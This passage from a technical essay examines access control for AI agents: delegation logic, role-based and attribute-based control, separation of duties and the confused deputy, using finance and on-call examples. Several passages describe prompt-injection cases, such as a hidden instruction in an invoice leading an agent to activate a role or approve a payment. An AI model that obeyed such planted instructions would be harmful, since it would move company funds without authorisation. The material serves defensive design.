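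The logic can express both ideas if each has its own relation. An appointment, such as $(\text{Bob as OnCall}) \Rightarrow \text{OnCall}$, adds powers, while adopting a member of *Roles* removes them. Suppose *Roles* contains ReadOnly, and servers let "OnCall as ReadOnly" read logs and do nothing else. Bob does not entirely trust a diagnostic program, so he runs it as "Bob as OnCall as ReadOnly". The appointment gives him the on-call powers, and ReadOnly removes most of them before the program starts. The program cannot recover them by itself, because adopting a role is a one-way step.

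### An agent for Alice or an agent for the role

$B \text{ for } A$ is the principal that speaks when $B$ acts on behalf of $A$ and $A$ has delegated to $B$. It is stronger than $B|A$ ($B$ quoting $A$), since anybody can claim to be quoting $A$. Abadi and colleagues write "$B \text{ serves } A$" for the delegation itself and define $B \text{ for } A$ as $(B \land D)|A$. Here $B \land D$ is the principal that says only what $B$ and $D$ both say, and $D$ is an imaginary delegation server that backs $B$ only when $A$ has delegated to $B$.

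The derivation can now include the incident agent. To keep the lines short, let $P$ stand for Alice as OnCall:

1. $P \text{ controls } (\text{Agent serves } P)$. The company lets on-call engineers delegate to the agent.
2. $P \text{ says } (\text{Agent serves } P)$. Alice does so at the start of her week.
3. $\text{Agent serves } P$, from lines 1 and 2.
4. $\text{Agent says } (P \text{ says restart})$. The agent passes on her order.
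5. $(\text{Agent for } P) \text{ says restart}$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $(\text{Agent for OnCall}) \text{ says restart}$, because $P \Rightarrow \text{OnCall}$ and "for" preserves "speaks for".

Because of line 6, the server's list can mention "Agent for OnCall" without naming Alice or Bob. The agent's request is also distinct from the role's own request, so the company could let both OnCall and Agent for OnCall restart the database, but let only OnCall delete it. Line 5 names the agent, the person and the role. Lampson and colleagues suggest writing the whole proof into the audit log, which would show whose order the agent claimed to be following.

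A simpler rota would contain $\text{Agent} \Rightarrow \text{OnCall}$. The agent could then act at three in the morning without anyone's delegation, and nothing would need to change on Monday. But this is plain "speaks for" again, so everything the agent outputs would count as the role's statement, including a line it copied from a log file. The server could not give the agent less power than the engineer, and no person would appear in the record. Lampson and colleagues advise handing over one's full authority only to a recipient one trusts as much as oneself.

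Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also prefer delegation for AI agents. They propose that agents should have their own identities and act only under a user's delegation, with conditions such as an expiry time or a requirement for secure hardware. Depending on a user's delegation is a practical problem for an agent on call at night, when the user may be logged out. In the design by Lampson and colleagues, a delegation lapses after about thirty minutes unless the delegator's machine renews it. For jobs that continue after the user logs out, they suggest that a separate, highly available program renew the delegation on the user's behalf, but they had not worked out the details.

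Delegation doesn't guarantee that the agent reports Alice's wishes correctly. Line 2 proves that she delegated to the agent, but line 4 depends on the agent's report of what she wants. If the agent misreads her message, or mistakes an instruction in a log file for hers, lines 5 and 6 still follow.

Alice also needs to be careful with her other agents. Abadi and colleagues prove that

$$B \text{ for } (A \text{ as } R) = (B \text{ for } A) \text{ as } R$$

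Suppose Alice gives a personal assistant unlimited authority to act for her. The assistant can then quote OnCall, and by this equation it becomes "Assistant for (Alice as OnCall)", although she never delegated her on-call work to it. A server obeys if its list admits the assistant. Alice can prevent this by delegating as "Alice as Personal", where Personal is in *Roles*. If the assistant then quotes OnCall, it acts for "Alice as Personal as OnCall", which is weaker than "Alice as OnCall" and is not her appointment on the rota.

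### Limiting what the role's holder can say

So far, Alice as OnCall can make the role say anything. The company could give the role few powers on its servers' lists, but Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, object to relying on these lists. SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, is an experimental internet standard for granting authority to holders of cryptographic keys. They point out that in the earlier logic, a user who wants a new restricted role has to find every object the role should reach and add the role to its list. If she isn't allowed to edit one of those lists, she can't create the role she wants.

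They also criticise how the 1993 semantics interprets role names. It gives each name a single meaning, shared by everyone who adopts the role. If Alice and Bob both use a role called "user", the same mathematical object has to describe both how Alice-as-user is weaker than Alice and how Bob-as-user is weaker than Bob.

Howell and Kotz give an example of the same flaw in a later semantics for names. A man names a doctor and lets the doctor speak for him on some matters, while a woman who knows everything is her own doctor. Because "doctor" must have one meaning that suits both, "his doctor" can in the worst case become equal to the man himself, and his doctor can then speak for him on everything. The example depends on an all-knowing patient, so it is more a mathematical defect than a likely attack. Clashing names are a more ordinary danger. If the payments team and the database team both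 write "OnCall" on their servers' lists, an engineer on call for databases may be able to restart the payment service.

For limited grants, Howell and Kotz introduce "$B$ speaks for $A$ regarding $T$", where $T$ is a set of statements. For every $s$ in $T$,

$$(B \stackrel{T}{\Rightarrow} A) \supset ((B \text{ says } s) \supset (A \text{ says } s))$$

The rota can now let Alice as OnCall speak for OnCall regarding restarts and log access. If she declares that she is selling the company's servers, that statement is not attributed to OnCall. $T$ can include times, so the rota could cover only restarts before nine on Monday. These limits can be set without changing any server's list.

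Limited grants also combine sensibly along a chain:

$$((C \stackrel{S}{\Rightarrow} B) \land (B \stackrel{T}{\Rightarrow} A)) \supset (C \stackrel{S \cap T}{\Rightarrow} A)$$

Suppose the rota lets Alice as OnCall speak for the role regarding restarts and logs, and she lets the agent speak for her regarding logs and status updates. Together, these grants let the agent speak for the role only regarding logs, the one subject both cover.

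Howell and Kotz conclude that roles are no longer necessary in the logic, though they expect "as" and "for" to remain useful for keeping implementations fast. But an organisation still needs roles in the logic, because a limit on subject matter does not show in which capacity someone spoke. If Alice, rather than Alice as OnCall, speaks for the role regarding restarts, a restart she orders for her hobby project again counts as the role's order. Of the four conditions for a valid instruction, the rota's statement establishes that the person holds the role, "as" expresses the capacity in which she speaks, and $T$ specifies the role's powers. The fourth condition, the required form, has to be met through the choice of channel.

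Howell and Kotz make names local so that they do not clash. "Payments' OnCall" and "Databases' OnCall" are separate principals, and each team controls the meaning of its own name. They admit that their semantics for such names is "at best opaque". The semantics also does not support appointing someone to a name for limited purposes, such as making a person "my barber" for shampoos only. A company could work around this by appointing Alice to the name without limits and restricting what the name may say for the company. This is arguably the better design, because the limits then belong to the role and still apply when Bob replaces Alice.

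### Letting each organisation define its own roles

In 2002, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*, built local names into RT, a family of policy languages for organisations that share resources but have no common authority. Every role in RT has an owner. $A.R$ means "$A$'s $R$ role", and only $A$ can define who belongs to it. $A$ does so by issuing credentials, which are signed statements in forms such as these:

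- $A.R \leftarrow D$ makes $D$ a member of the role.
- $A.R \leftarrow B.R_1$ makes every member of $B$'s role $R_1$ a member of $A.R$, so it delegates part of the role's definition to $B$.
- $A.R \leftarrow A.R_1.R_2$ delegates to everyone in a role. If $B$ is a member of $A.R_1$, then every member of $B.R_2$ is a member of $A.R$.
- $A.R \leftarrow B_1.R_1 \cap B_2.R_2$ admits anyone who belongs to both of the roles on the right.

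Li and colleagues illustrate these with an invented web publisher, EPub, which gives a discount to students who are also preferred customers. EPub lets its parent company decide who is a preferred customer, and the parent company accepts all members of the engineering society IEEE. EPub lets accredited universities decide who is a student, and an accrediting board decides which universities are accredited. A student at StateU who belongs to IEEE can therefore prove that she qualifies, even if EPub has never heard of StateU.

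The on-call role needs only two credentials:

$$\text{Company.onCall} \leftarrow \text{Rota.current} \qquad \text{Rota.current} \leftarrow \text{Alice}$$

Alice is now on call, but she cannot put Eli on call, because she has no authority to define either role. The 1992 logic needed a special restriction to stop her from doing so. RT also allows roles with parameters, so the company can distinguish onCall(payments) from onCall(databases). If an outside firm, HostCo, looks after the databases at weekends, the company can add HostCo.onCall to its own role and leave HostCo to manage its own staff.

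The company needs to know what HostCo means by "onCall", since the role might include trainees. RT uses a shared document to define the role names and the conditions under which an organisation should issue each credential. This can establish a common meaning, but the company still has to trust HostCo to follow the document.

An extension called RT$^D$ handles acting in a role. Without it, a person uses all of her roles in every request. With it, Alice can activate a single role and pass the activation to the incident agent, by issuing a credential labelled "Alice as Company.onCall". Li and colleagues write the result as

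$$\text{forRole}(\text{Agent}, \text{Alice}, \text{Company.onCall})$$

This means that the agent is acting for Alice in her capacity as a member of the on-call role. The activation depends on her membership, so the agent can no longer use it if the rota's credential for her lapses. Acting for a member is also strictly weaker than being one. The agent can use the role's access, but the activation gives it no authority over who belongs to any role.

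RT keeps track of the people behind an agent even when it acts for several at once. Li and colleagues describe a small organisation in which managers may submit and approve purchase orders but may not approve their own. RT expresses this with an operator that requires two different people, one for each role. Suppose the accounts-payable agent prepares a payment on behalf of Eli and records its approval on behalf of Dana. The payment can go through although one agent handled both steps, because the rule applies to the people the agent acts for. If the agent did both steps on behalf of Dana, the payment would fail. This is the right result for a shared agent, because the purpose of the rule is to make two people agree.

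All the memberships in RT can be worked out in polynomial time when the number of variables in each credential is fixed, which makes RT more practical to compute than the general problem in the 1993 calculus. This is partly because credentials can only add members. The company therefore cannot write a credential that admits everyone on the rota except people on leave, and has to keep those people off the rota instead.

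RT$^D$ also does not limit how many times an activation can be passed on. The agent can pass Alice's activation to a sub-agent, which can pass it to another. Li and colleagues rely on auditing to control this, since every step keeps Alice's name and each request can be traced back to her.

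## How do access control systems turn a role into permissions?

A rota can show that Bob is on call, and a credential can show that the incident agent is acting for him. The server also needs a record of what the on-call role may do. Role-based access control (RBAC) provides this by assigning permissions to roles, and roles to users. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) described an early version at NIST. The paper argued that employees' access should depend on their function, and that they should not be free to pass it on, because they usually don't own the information they work with. A doctor who may prescribe medicine, for example, cannot give that power to a nurse. Many systems of the time instead let whoever controlled a file decide who else could open it.

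### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules, a person can perform an operation only if she has an active role, the organisation has authorised her for that role, and it has authorised the role for that operation. Sandhu and colleagues developed these rules into a family of models. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) then combined the research with features of commercial products. According to NIST, the proposal became a United States industry standard, INCITS 359, in 2004.

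The core model has users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$. A session is a stretch of use by one user, such as a login or an open window. Two relations connect the sets:

$$UA \subseteq U \times R \qquad PA \subseteq P \times R$$

$UA$ lists which users hold which roles, and $PA$ lists which permissions belong to which roles. A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users, and the same goes for roles and permissions. Each session $s$ belongs to one user for as long as it lasts, and that user activates some of her roles in it:

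$$\text{roles}(s) \subseteq \{r \mid (\text{user}(s), r) \in UA\}$$

The session's permissions are the union of the permissions of its active roles:

$$\text{perms}(s) = \bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{roles}(s)} \{p \mid (p, r) \in PA\}$$

Sandhu and colleagues add two optional parts. A role hierarchy lets a senior role inherit the permissions of the roles below it. Constraints rule out certain configurations, for example by allowing a role only one member at a time. A maximum number of members is easy to enforce, but a minimum is harder, because the system may not know that the only person in a role has disappeared. A company can therefore prevent two people from holding the on-call role at once more easily than it can guarantee that someone always holds it.

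Both papers define a user as a human for simplicity, but note that the concept can include autonomous agents. The accounts-payable agent's account can therefore appear in $UA$, like Dana's or Eli's.

Permissions work best when they name a business operation. Ferraiolo and Kuhn compare a bank teller who records deposits with a supervisor who corrects them. Both need to read and write the same fields of the same files, so file permissions would give them the same access. The bank can instead give the teller permission to run the deposit program and the supervisor permission to run the correction program. For the same reason, a company should give the agent permission to "create a draft payment" rather than "write to the payments database", which might also allow it to mark a payment as approved.

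### Which permissions Dana and Eli have

Suppose the company defines three roles. FinanceStaff can read invoices and purchase orders. AccountsPayable can edit supplier records and create draft payments. Controller can approve payments. AccountsPayable and Controller both sit above FinanceStaff in the hierarchy, so they inherit its permissions. The company gives Eli the AccountsPayable role. It gives Dana the Controller role, and also AccountsPayable because she covers for Eli when he is away.

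| User | Active roles | Read invoices and orders | Edit suppliers, draft payments | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | FinanceStaff | yes | no | no |
| Eli | AccountsPayable | yes | yes | no |
| Dana | FinanceStaff | yes | no | no |
| Dana | AccountsPayable | yes | yes | no |
| Dana | Controller | yes | no | yes |
| Dana | AccountsPayable and Controller | yes | yes | yes |

Neither of them holds FinanceStaff directly, but in the model by Sandhu and colleagues, users may activate any role junior to one they hold. Eli cannot activate Controller, because $UA$ doesn't contain the pair (Eli, Controller). The table applies only to systems where a senior role automatically includes the permissions of its junior roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues leave this to each product, so in some systems Dana might have to activate FinanceStaff separately before she could read the invoice she is approving.

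Sessions guard against slips in the same way as the weaker roles in the "speaks for" logic. Dana can leave Controller inactive while she tidies supplier records. This protection depends on Dana, since in the 1996 model users choose which of their roles to activate. It would protect an agent much less, because if the company gave the agent both roles and let it choose between them, an instruction hidden in an invoice might cause it to activate Controller. Something outside the agent, such as the payment system, should choose its active roles.

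### Rules over attributes and relationships

A table of roles and permissions can't account for the size of a payment, but attribute-based access control (ABAC) can. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC as granting or denying a request by applying policies to attributes of the subject (whoever makes the request), attributes of the object (the resource) and environment conditions, such as the time and the current threat level. A role is one attribute of the subject, so the guide treats role-based access control (RBAC) as a special case of ABAC.

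One such rule can cover both the end-of-quarter limit on Dana's approvals and a new requirement that someone has verified the supplier's details. For a person $a$, a payment $p$ and a time $t$, the payment system permits approval exactly when

$$\text{Controller} \in \text{roles}(a) \;\land\; \text{amount}(p) \le L(t) \;\land\; \text{status}(p) = \text{verified}$$

Here $\text{roles}(a)$ is the set of roles active in $a$'s session, $\text{status}(p)$ is the supplier's status, and $L(t)$ is $50,000 in the last week of a quarter and $200,000 otherwise. Dana can approve $80,000 for a verified supplier mid-quarter. In the last week the system refuses the same approval, so the company no longer has to deal with one that is forbidden but valid. The system also refuses a $900 payment at any time of year if the supplier's bank details changed that morning and nobody has checked them.

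This would be awkward to reproduce in pure RBAC. The company might create a QuarterEndController role with a lower limit and move Dana into it four times a year, then add more roles for other conditions. Hu and colleagues call this growth in special-purpose roles "role explosion".

ABAC has a drawback too, because anyone who can change an attribute can change the access decision. Eli and the agent may both be able to edit supplier records. If the supplier's status is an ordinary field in that record, either of them can change it to satisfy part of the rule meant to check their work. The company should prevent both of them from editing that field. Hu and colleagues also suggest recording who issued an attribute and how recently someone checked it, so that the access decision can take this into account.

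Relationship-based access control (ReBAC), a third option, decides requests by following links between people, groups and resources. For instance, an agent may read an invoice because the invoice belongs to a supplier account and the account belongs to the agent's team. In an issue-tracking example from OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, an agent that is a member of a project can read every issue in it. An administrator can instead assign the agent to a single issue, which lets it edit that issue and see nothing else. ReBAC suits an agent that handles a specific set of cases, such as the invoices of twenty suppliers. A payment limit that depends on the date is easier to express as an attribute rule, and a system can use both methods together.

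### A shared role or one of the agent's own

The company can give the accounts-payable agent its permissions either by making it a member of AccountsPayable, alongside Eli, or by creating a narrower role for it.

Making the agent a member of the role is quick, and if the company moves to a new invoice system, one change to the role covers both Eli and the agent. But the agent also receives permissions that the company added with Eli in mind. AccountsPayable lets its members both edit a supplier's bank details and draft a payment to that supplier. The company may accept this combination for an analyst it knows, but it is riskier for an agent that reads email from strangers all day, because one convincing fake message could lead the agent to do both.

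The company could give the agent its own role, say InvoiceAgent, with permission to read invoices and purchase orders and create draft payments, but not to edit bank details. It can place InvoiceAgent below AccountsPayable in the hierarchy. Eli then inherits all the agent's permissions, so he can finish its work by hand if it fails, but the agent doesn't inherit his.

Microsoft's security guidance recommends this second approach, advising companies to build agents' roles around discrete tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or organisation charts. It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing. It describes a failure in which a team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick, then adds write access without rethinking the role when the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds. An agent can also gain a lot of power by holding several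 modest roles at once.

Narrow roles take work to define. Companies often derive employees' roles from records of who already has which permissions, but a new agent has no such history. *PRISM* (2026) describes finding an agent's role by experiment, removing a tool and checking whether the agent can still finish the task. The resulting roles had 78.3% less authorisation than full access, and a measure of how far damage could spread fell from 100% to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, and failing about one in five would be tolerable for an agent that hands difficult invoices to a person, but not for one that restarts servers at night.

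Some products restrict which roles and permissions customers can give an agent. In Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, administrators cannot assign the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role to an agent identity. Microsoft explains that such roles assume a careful human administrator. It also blocks agents from receiving some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to its cloud services, even with an administrator's consent. These include permissions to manage all applications and all user accounts.

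Many of the blocked powers are powers over access itself. Sandhu and colleagues had already separated such administrative permissions from ordinary ones, and the separation is especially useful here because an agent that can edit role assignments can give itself any role in the system. Entra is less strict about other powers than Microsoft's description of "lower privileged roles" suggests. Agents may hold the Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator roles, which cover a company's email and shared documents. Companies also cannot give agents custom Entra roles, so they may have to choose a built-in role that is broader than the job, or use Graph permissions instead. A payment system that keeps its own roles needs its own limits, since blocking Global Administrator in Entra doesn't stop someone from making the agent a Controller in the payment system.

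### Recording which team a request is for

Alice belongs to both the payments team and the database team. When she asks a shared agent to restart something, her list of roles doesn't show which team she is acting for.

CAIPE, an open-source platform for running AI agents in engineering organisations, records a user's roles separately from the team she is acting for. CAIPE's *Roles vs Scopes* explains that roles list what she is qualified to do and the active team shows whom she represents today. Building the team into each role would require roles such as "can use the ticket search as Platform" and "can use the ticket search as Security", and the number of roles would grow with the number of users and teams.

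If Alice posts in the payments team's Slack channel, the request goes through these steps:

1. The Slack bot looks up which team owns the channel and checks that Alice is a member.
2. It asks the identity server for a token, a signed digital pass, that names Alice and carries the claim `active_team=payments`.
3. It compares the team in the token with the team it requested, and stops if they differ.
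4. When the agent calls a tool, a gateway verifies the token and asks OpenFGA whether Alice's stored relationships allow the call.

Relying on the claim alone would be unsafe because the identity server writes the team's name into the token without checking membership. A faulty or hostile client could obtain a token for the finance team on behalf of someone who has never worked there. The gateway therefore relies on membership records that the client cannot edit. The comparison in step 3 addresses a known weakness in how CAIPE configures its identity server. Several teams' settings can write to the same claim, and the last one to run determines its value.

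The active team has to limit what Alice can access, as well as appear in the log. If the gateway checked only whether any of her teams could use a tool, she would have both teams' access in either channel. CAIPE does not limit every request this way, because requests from its web interface usually carry no active team, and global administrators bypass the checks on tools, agents and teams.

The active team also doesn't establish what capacity someone is speaking in. If Dana writes in the finance channel, CAIPE's method can show that the request is for finance, but not that she is approving something as controller.

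### Separation of duties

Separation of duties forbids any one person from performing two conflicting steps. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the standard example of initiating a payment and authorising it. According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, the rule is meant to make fraud and major errors impossible unless people collude.

The static form restricts who may hold which roles. The 2001 proposal writes each restriction as a pair $(rs, n)$, where $rs$ is a set of roles and nobody may hold $n$ or more of them. If a company divides purchasing into four roles and sets $n = 3$, an employee may hold any two. For the finance team, the pair is

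$$(\{\text{AccountsPayable}, \text{Controller}\},\ 2)$$

Under this rule, Dana has to give up AccountsPayable. The restriction also covers inherited roles, so the company cannot get around it by appointing her to a new FinanceDirector role above both. Sandhu and colleagues suggest a matching restriction on permissions, which bars two conflicting roles from holding the same permission. This would stop an administrator from mistakenly adding "approve payments" to AccountsPayable and so giving that power to Eli and any agent in the role.

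Static separation is easy to check, but it can be too rigid. Because Dana can't hold the AccountsPayable role, nobody can draft a payment while Eli is on holiday. Ferraiolo and Kuhn warn that such a policy may cost a business more than the fraud it prevents.

Dynamic separation is more flexible, but the term covers two different rules. In the 2001 proposal, a user may hold both roles but may not activate both in one session, which removes the last row of the table above. The rule works well when leaving a role also closes the work done in it. In the proposal's example, a cashier who wants to act as cashier supervisor must first drop the cashier role, which forces the cash drawer to close. A draft payment stays open when its creator changes roles, so Dana could create one as AccountsPayable, switch to Controller and approve it. She might also be able to use both roles at the same time, in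 separate windows. The proposal describes limits "within or across" a user's sessions, but its formula tests each session separately, so two windows with one role each would pass.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's earlier version avoids this by checking each payment separately. A person may initiate some payments and authorise others, but may not authorise one she initiated. They point out that the system must then check the user's identity as well as her role.

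*ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, has a governed mode in which nobody may publish a version that they wrote, even if they are otherwise allowed to review documents. The server enforces this rule when a document's status changes, so a modified user interface cannot bypass it.

### How a shared agent defeats the rule

If the company adopts the strictest of these arrangements, Dana holds only the Controller role, so she cannot draft payments. She asks the agent to raise a payment of $18,000 to Harlow. The agent creates the draft from its own account, `ap-agent`, and Dana approves it in the payment system.

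| Rule | What the system compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static separation | Dana holds Controller, `ap-agent` holds InvoiceAgent | passes |
| Dynamic separation by session | Each session has one active role | passes |
| Separation by payment | `ap-agent` created it, Dana approved it | passes |
| Separation by payment, with requester | Dana requested it, Dana approved it | refuses |

The log shows two identities, but only one person made any decision. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that separation of duties fails if the same person has two user identifiers. A shared agent gives everyone on the team a second identifier. It also lets Dana draft again, which static separation had prevented.

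The remedy is to carry the requester's identity into the check, so that the rule applies to the people behind the agent, as it does in RT. For each payment $p$, let $I(p)$ be the set of people whose instructions created or changed it. The system lets a person $a$ approve $p$ only if

$$\text{Controller} \in \text{roles}(a) \;\land\; a \notin I(p)$$

$I(p)$ is just another attribute of the payment, so the company can add the second condition to its existing approval rule. $I(p)$ has to be a set because several people may contribute to one payment. If Eli requests a payment and Dana tells the agent to change the account number, both belong in $I(p)$, and Dana can no longer approve the payment.

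The names in $I(p)$ should come from the system that authenticated each message, such as the chat service, not from a field the agent fills in. Otherwise, an agent that misread the conversation or followed an instruction in a malicious invoice could record Dana's request as Eli's. Microsoft advises companies to log which user an agent is acting for. A log helps investigators afterwards, but only a check at the moment of approval stops the payment. If agents write documents, *ContextNest*'s rule also needs to take the author's name from the authenticating system, because it compares the publisher with the recorded author.

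It is harder to tell who requested a payment when the work is scheduled. If the agent drafts a payment overnight because an invoice arrived, nobody requested that particular payment, so the company could leave $I(p)$ empty and treat Dana's approval as the only human check. But if Dana wrote the standing instruction to pay every invoice Harlow sends, she effectively requested each payment, and a cautious company would include her in $I(p)$.

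Separation of duties can also leave a small team with nobody to approve a payment. If Dana requests one herself, Eli has no power to approve it, so the company needs a second controller or a named deputy. The rule also cannot ensure that the two people involved think independently. If Dana persuades Eli to make the request for her, she can approve it and the payment goes through.

### Are roles too coarse for agents?

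Some researchers argue that roles do not suit agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes role membership as too coarse for decisions about individual tool calls. A "support assistant" role covers permissions that should vary with the user, the customer relationship, the ticket's state and the data's sensitivity. The paper also finds weaknesses in the alternatives. For example, rules based on relationships cannot express whether a sequence of steps stays within an approved purpose.

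In *SoK*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) object that roles are static. An agent's trustworthiness can change while it works, for example when it reads a document containing hidden instructions, but its permissions stay the same. They call for authorisation that adapts to risk.

Agents also choose their own steps, so a task does not determine which permissions it needs. To resolve a mismatch, the accounts-payable agent could compare the invoice and the purchase order inside the company's systems, or upload both to an outside document service. Both plans may work, but the second discloses company data. Zhou and Zhang express the choice formally. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve goal $g$ to at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions granted. The agent should look for

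$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

A broad role makes $G$ large, so the agent has little reason to prefer the less intrusive plan.

Task-based access control narrows $G$. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a version in which the system identifies the tools a task needs and the operations it needs on each, grants those permissions when the task starts, and withdraws them when it ends.

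Defenders of roles reply that the two methods serve different purposes. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) proposes that a role should set the upper limit on an agent's access, while task rules restrict each step within that limit. OpenFGA's guidance for agents recommends the same approach. The idea is also implicit in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original rules, which state that a user can perform an operation *only if* her role permits it, and so allow further restrictions. Their example is a trainee who holds the Supervisor role but may use only some of its operations.

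In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much limiting an agent's permissions by role, and then by task, reduces its exposure. The dataset contains 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, each task labelled with which of fifteen permissions it needs. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and used an agent with all fifteen as the baseline. On 100 test tasks, limiting the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

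This is good evidence that a role alone gives an agent far more access than most tasks need. But the measure also counts permissions that the system wrongly removed, and the combined design denied 23% of tasks a permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should wrongly deny permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and keep precision high, and no configuration met both conditions. The tasks were also synthetic, and real requests are probably vaguer.

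A role limit is still useful alongside a permission predictor, even though it added little in Noyan's results. On ordinary tasks, the predictor alone removed 84.2% of the exposure. The role removed only 0.2 percentage points more, and in both cases where it made a difference, it blocked a permission the task needed. But the predictor uses a natural-language task description, so an attacker who can influence that description can make it grant too much. A role limit doesn't depend on the description, so it still holds when the predictor fails.

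Noyan also tested bans on risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. When the bans applied in advance to a department's whole role, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would not have used both permissions. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when a task has already used the first, but did not test this. Static and dynamic separation of duties involve the same trade-off.

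Roles are therefore too coarse to be an agent's only control, but they are still useful for setting a limit that neither the agent nor its messages can change. Sandhu and colleagues left control over sequences of operations to other mechanisms built on top of roles. When Eli asks the accounts-payable agent to chase forty mismatched invoices, the InvoiceAgent role would allow it to read invoices and draft payments, but the task requires only permission to read invoices and email the forty suppliers. If the agent finds an invoice that the company should clearly pay, it should have to request drafting access before it creates the payment, and that access should not let it approve the payment.

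## Whose permissions apply when a team shares one agent?

A narrow role limits what the accounts-payable agent can do, but Dana and Eli have their own permissions, which differ from the agent's. When Eli asks the agent to open a document, the document system could check Eli's access, the agent's, or both. This choice determines whether sharing an agent gives people access they would not otherwise have.

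### Four rules for one finance team

To keep the sets small, suppose the agent can read the ledger, draft payments and read contracts. Dana can read the ledger, draft payments and approve payments. Eli is new in this example and can only read the ledger. Let $A$ be the agent's permissions, $P(u)$ the permissions of the person $u$ who makes a request, and $M$ the set of people who share the agent. The company could adopt any of these rules:

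| Rule | What the agent may use | When Dana asks | When Eli asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's permissions | $P(u)$ | read ledger, draft payment, approve payment | read ledger |
| Agent's own | $A$ | read ledger, draft payment, read contracts | read ledger, draft payment, read contracts |
| Intersection | $P(u) \cap A$ | read ledger, draft payment | read ledger |
| What every member has | $A \cap \bigcap_{m \in M} P(m)$ | read ledger | read ledger |

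Only the agent's-own rule lets people use permissions through the agent that they don't have themselves. Eli gains two, and Dana gains one, which leaves her with all four. Under the other rules, the agent's permissions for a request are always a subset of the requester's.

Under the requester rule, the agent can approve payments when Dana asks, even though the company left approval out of the agent's own permissions. She could then have the agent both draft and approve a payment with one instruction, which defeats separation of duties.

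Under intersection, the agent has no approval rights, but it also cannot use its access to contracts, because neither Dana nor Eli has that access. It therefore cannot compare invoiced prices with agreed ones, even if the company wants it to.

The every-member rule is strict because everyone in the channel can read the agent's answer. Suppose the company now lets Dana read contracts too, and she asks the agent in the team's channel what price Harlow agreed to. Intersection allows the request because Dana and the agent both have access, so the agent posts the price where Eli can see it. The every-member rule would refuse the request because Eli can't read contracts.

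The rule also blocks many other requests. Adding someone to the channel can only shrink the agent's permissions, and an intern with little access could reduce them to almost nothing. The rule also stops Dana from having the agent draft a payment, although the draft need not reveal anything to Eli. A company could apply the every-member rule only to information that the agent posts for the whole channel, and use intersection for everything else. Alternatively, the agent could send Dana the contract price privately.

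### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a program that had more access than its users. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates code) in a directory called SYSX. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the file that held Tymshare's billing records, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to overwrite it, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

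Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user and another from Tymshare, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

Under the agent's-own rule, Eli is in the same position as the Tymshare user. He cannot open a contract himself, but he can name one and the agent will open it with its own access. The company may want this. If it gave the agent access to contracts so that everyone in finance could ask about them, the agent is not a confused deputy. But if an administrator added that access for price checks and forgot that Eli could ask for contracts, the company has repeated Tymshare's mistake.

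The requester rule would have protected the billing file, because the compiler would have had only the user's access. But the compiler could not have written its statistics either, since users had no right to change the statistics file. The rule also leaves a risk when the agent works for someone with broad permissions, because it may follow instructions hidden in what it reads. For example, an agent working with Dana's permissions could approve a payment because an invoice contained a hidden instruction to do so. Anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, which a Trojan horse can exploit. Hardy calls this the companion problem.

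Intersection stops Eli from using access that only the agent has, and it stops the hidden instruction in the invoice from making the agent use Dana's power to approve. It has the same drawback as the requester rule, because the agent can no longer do anything that its users cannot. It also doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain. While the agent works for Dana, the instruction could still get it to draft a payment to the wrong account, because she and the agent are both allowed to draft payments. The every-member rule would prevent that in this example, but only because Eli isn't allowed to draft payments.

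Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by declaring which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would keep a separate one for its statistics. A user could then no longer make the compiler write to the billing file by typing its name.

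Dana's request to the accounts-payable agent could carry a capability to draft one payment to Harlow's recorded account. A hidden instruction could name another account, but the agent couldn't pay it. This protects better than any of the four rules because it limits the agent to the task as well as to a set of permissions. However, the finance system has to support capabilities. Hardy warns that some systems that added them to older mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

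### Claude Tag

Anthropic's Claude Tag, which works in the chat service Slack, acts with its own permissions in shared channels. An administrator gives Claude its own accounts in the connected services. When Anthropic introduced this design in June 2026, Claude had a separate identity for each private channel and one identity for all the public channels in a workspace. In a legal channel, Claude cannot access code unless an administrator has granted it that access there. What Claude learns in a private channel does not appear in the wider workspace.

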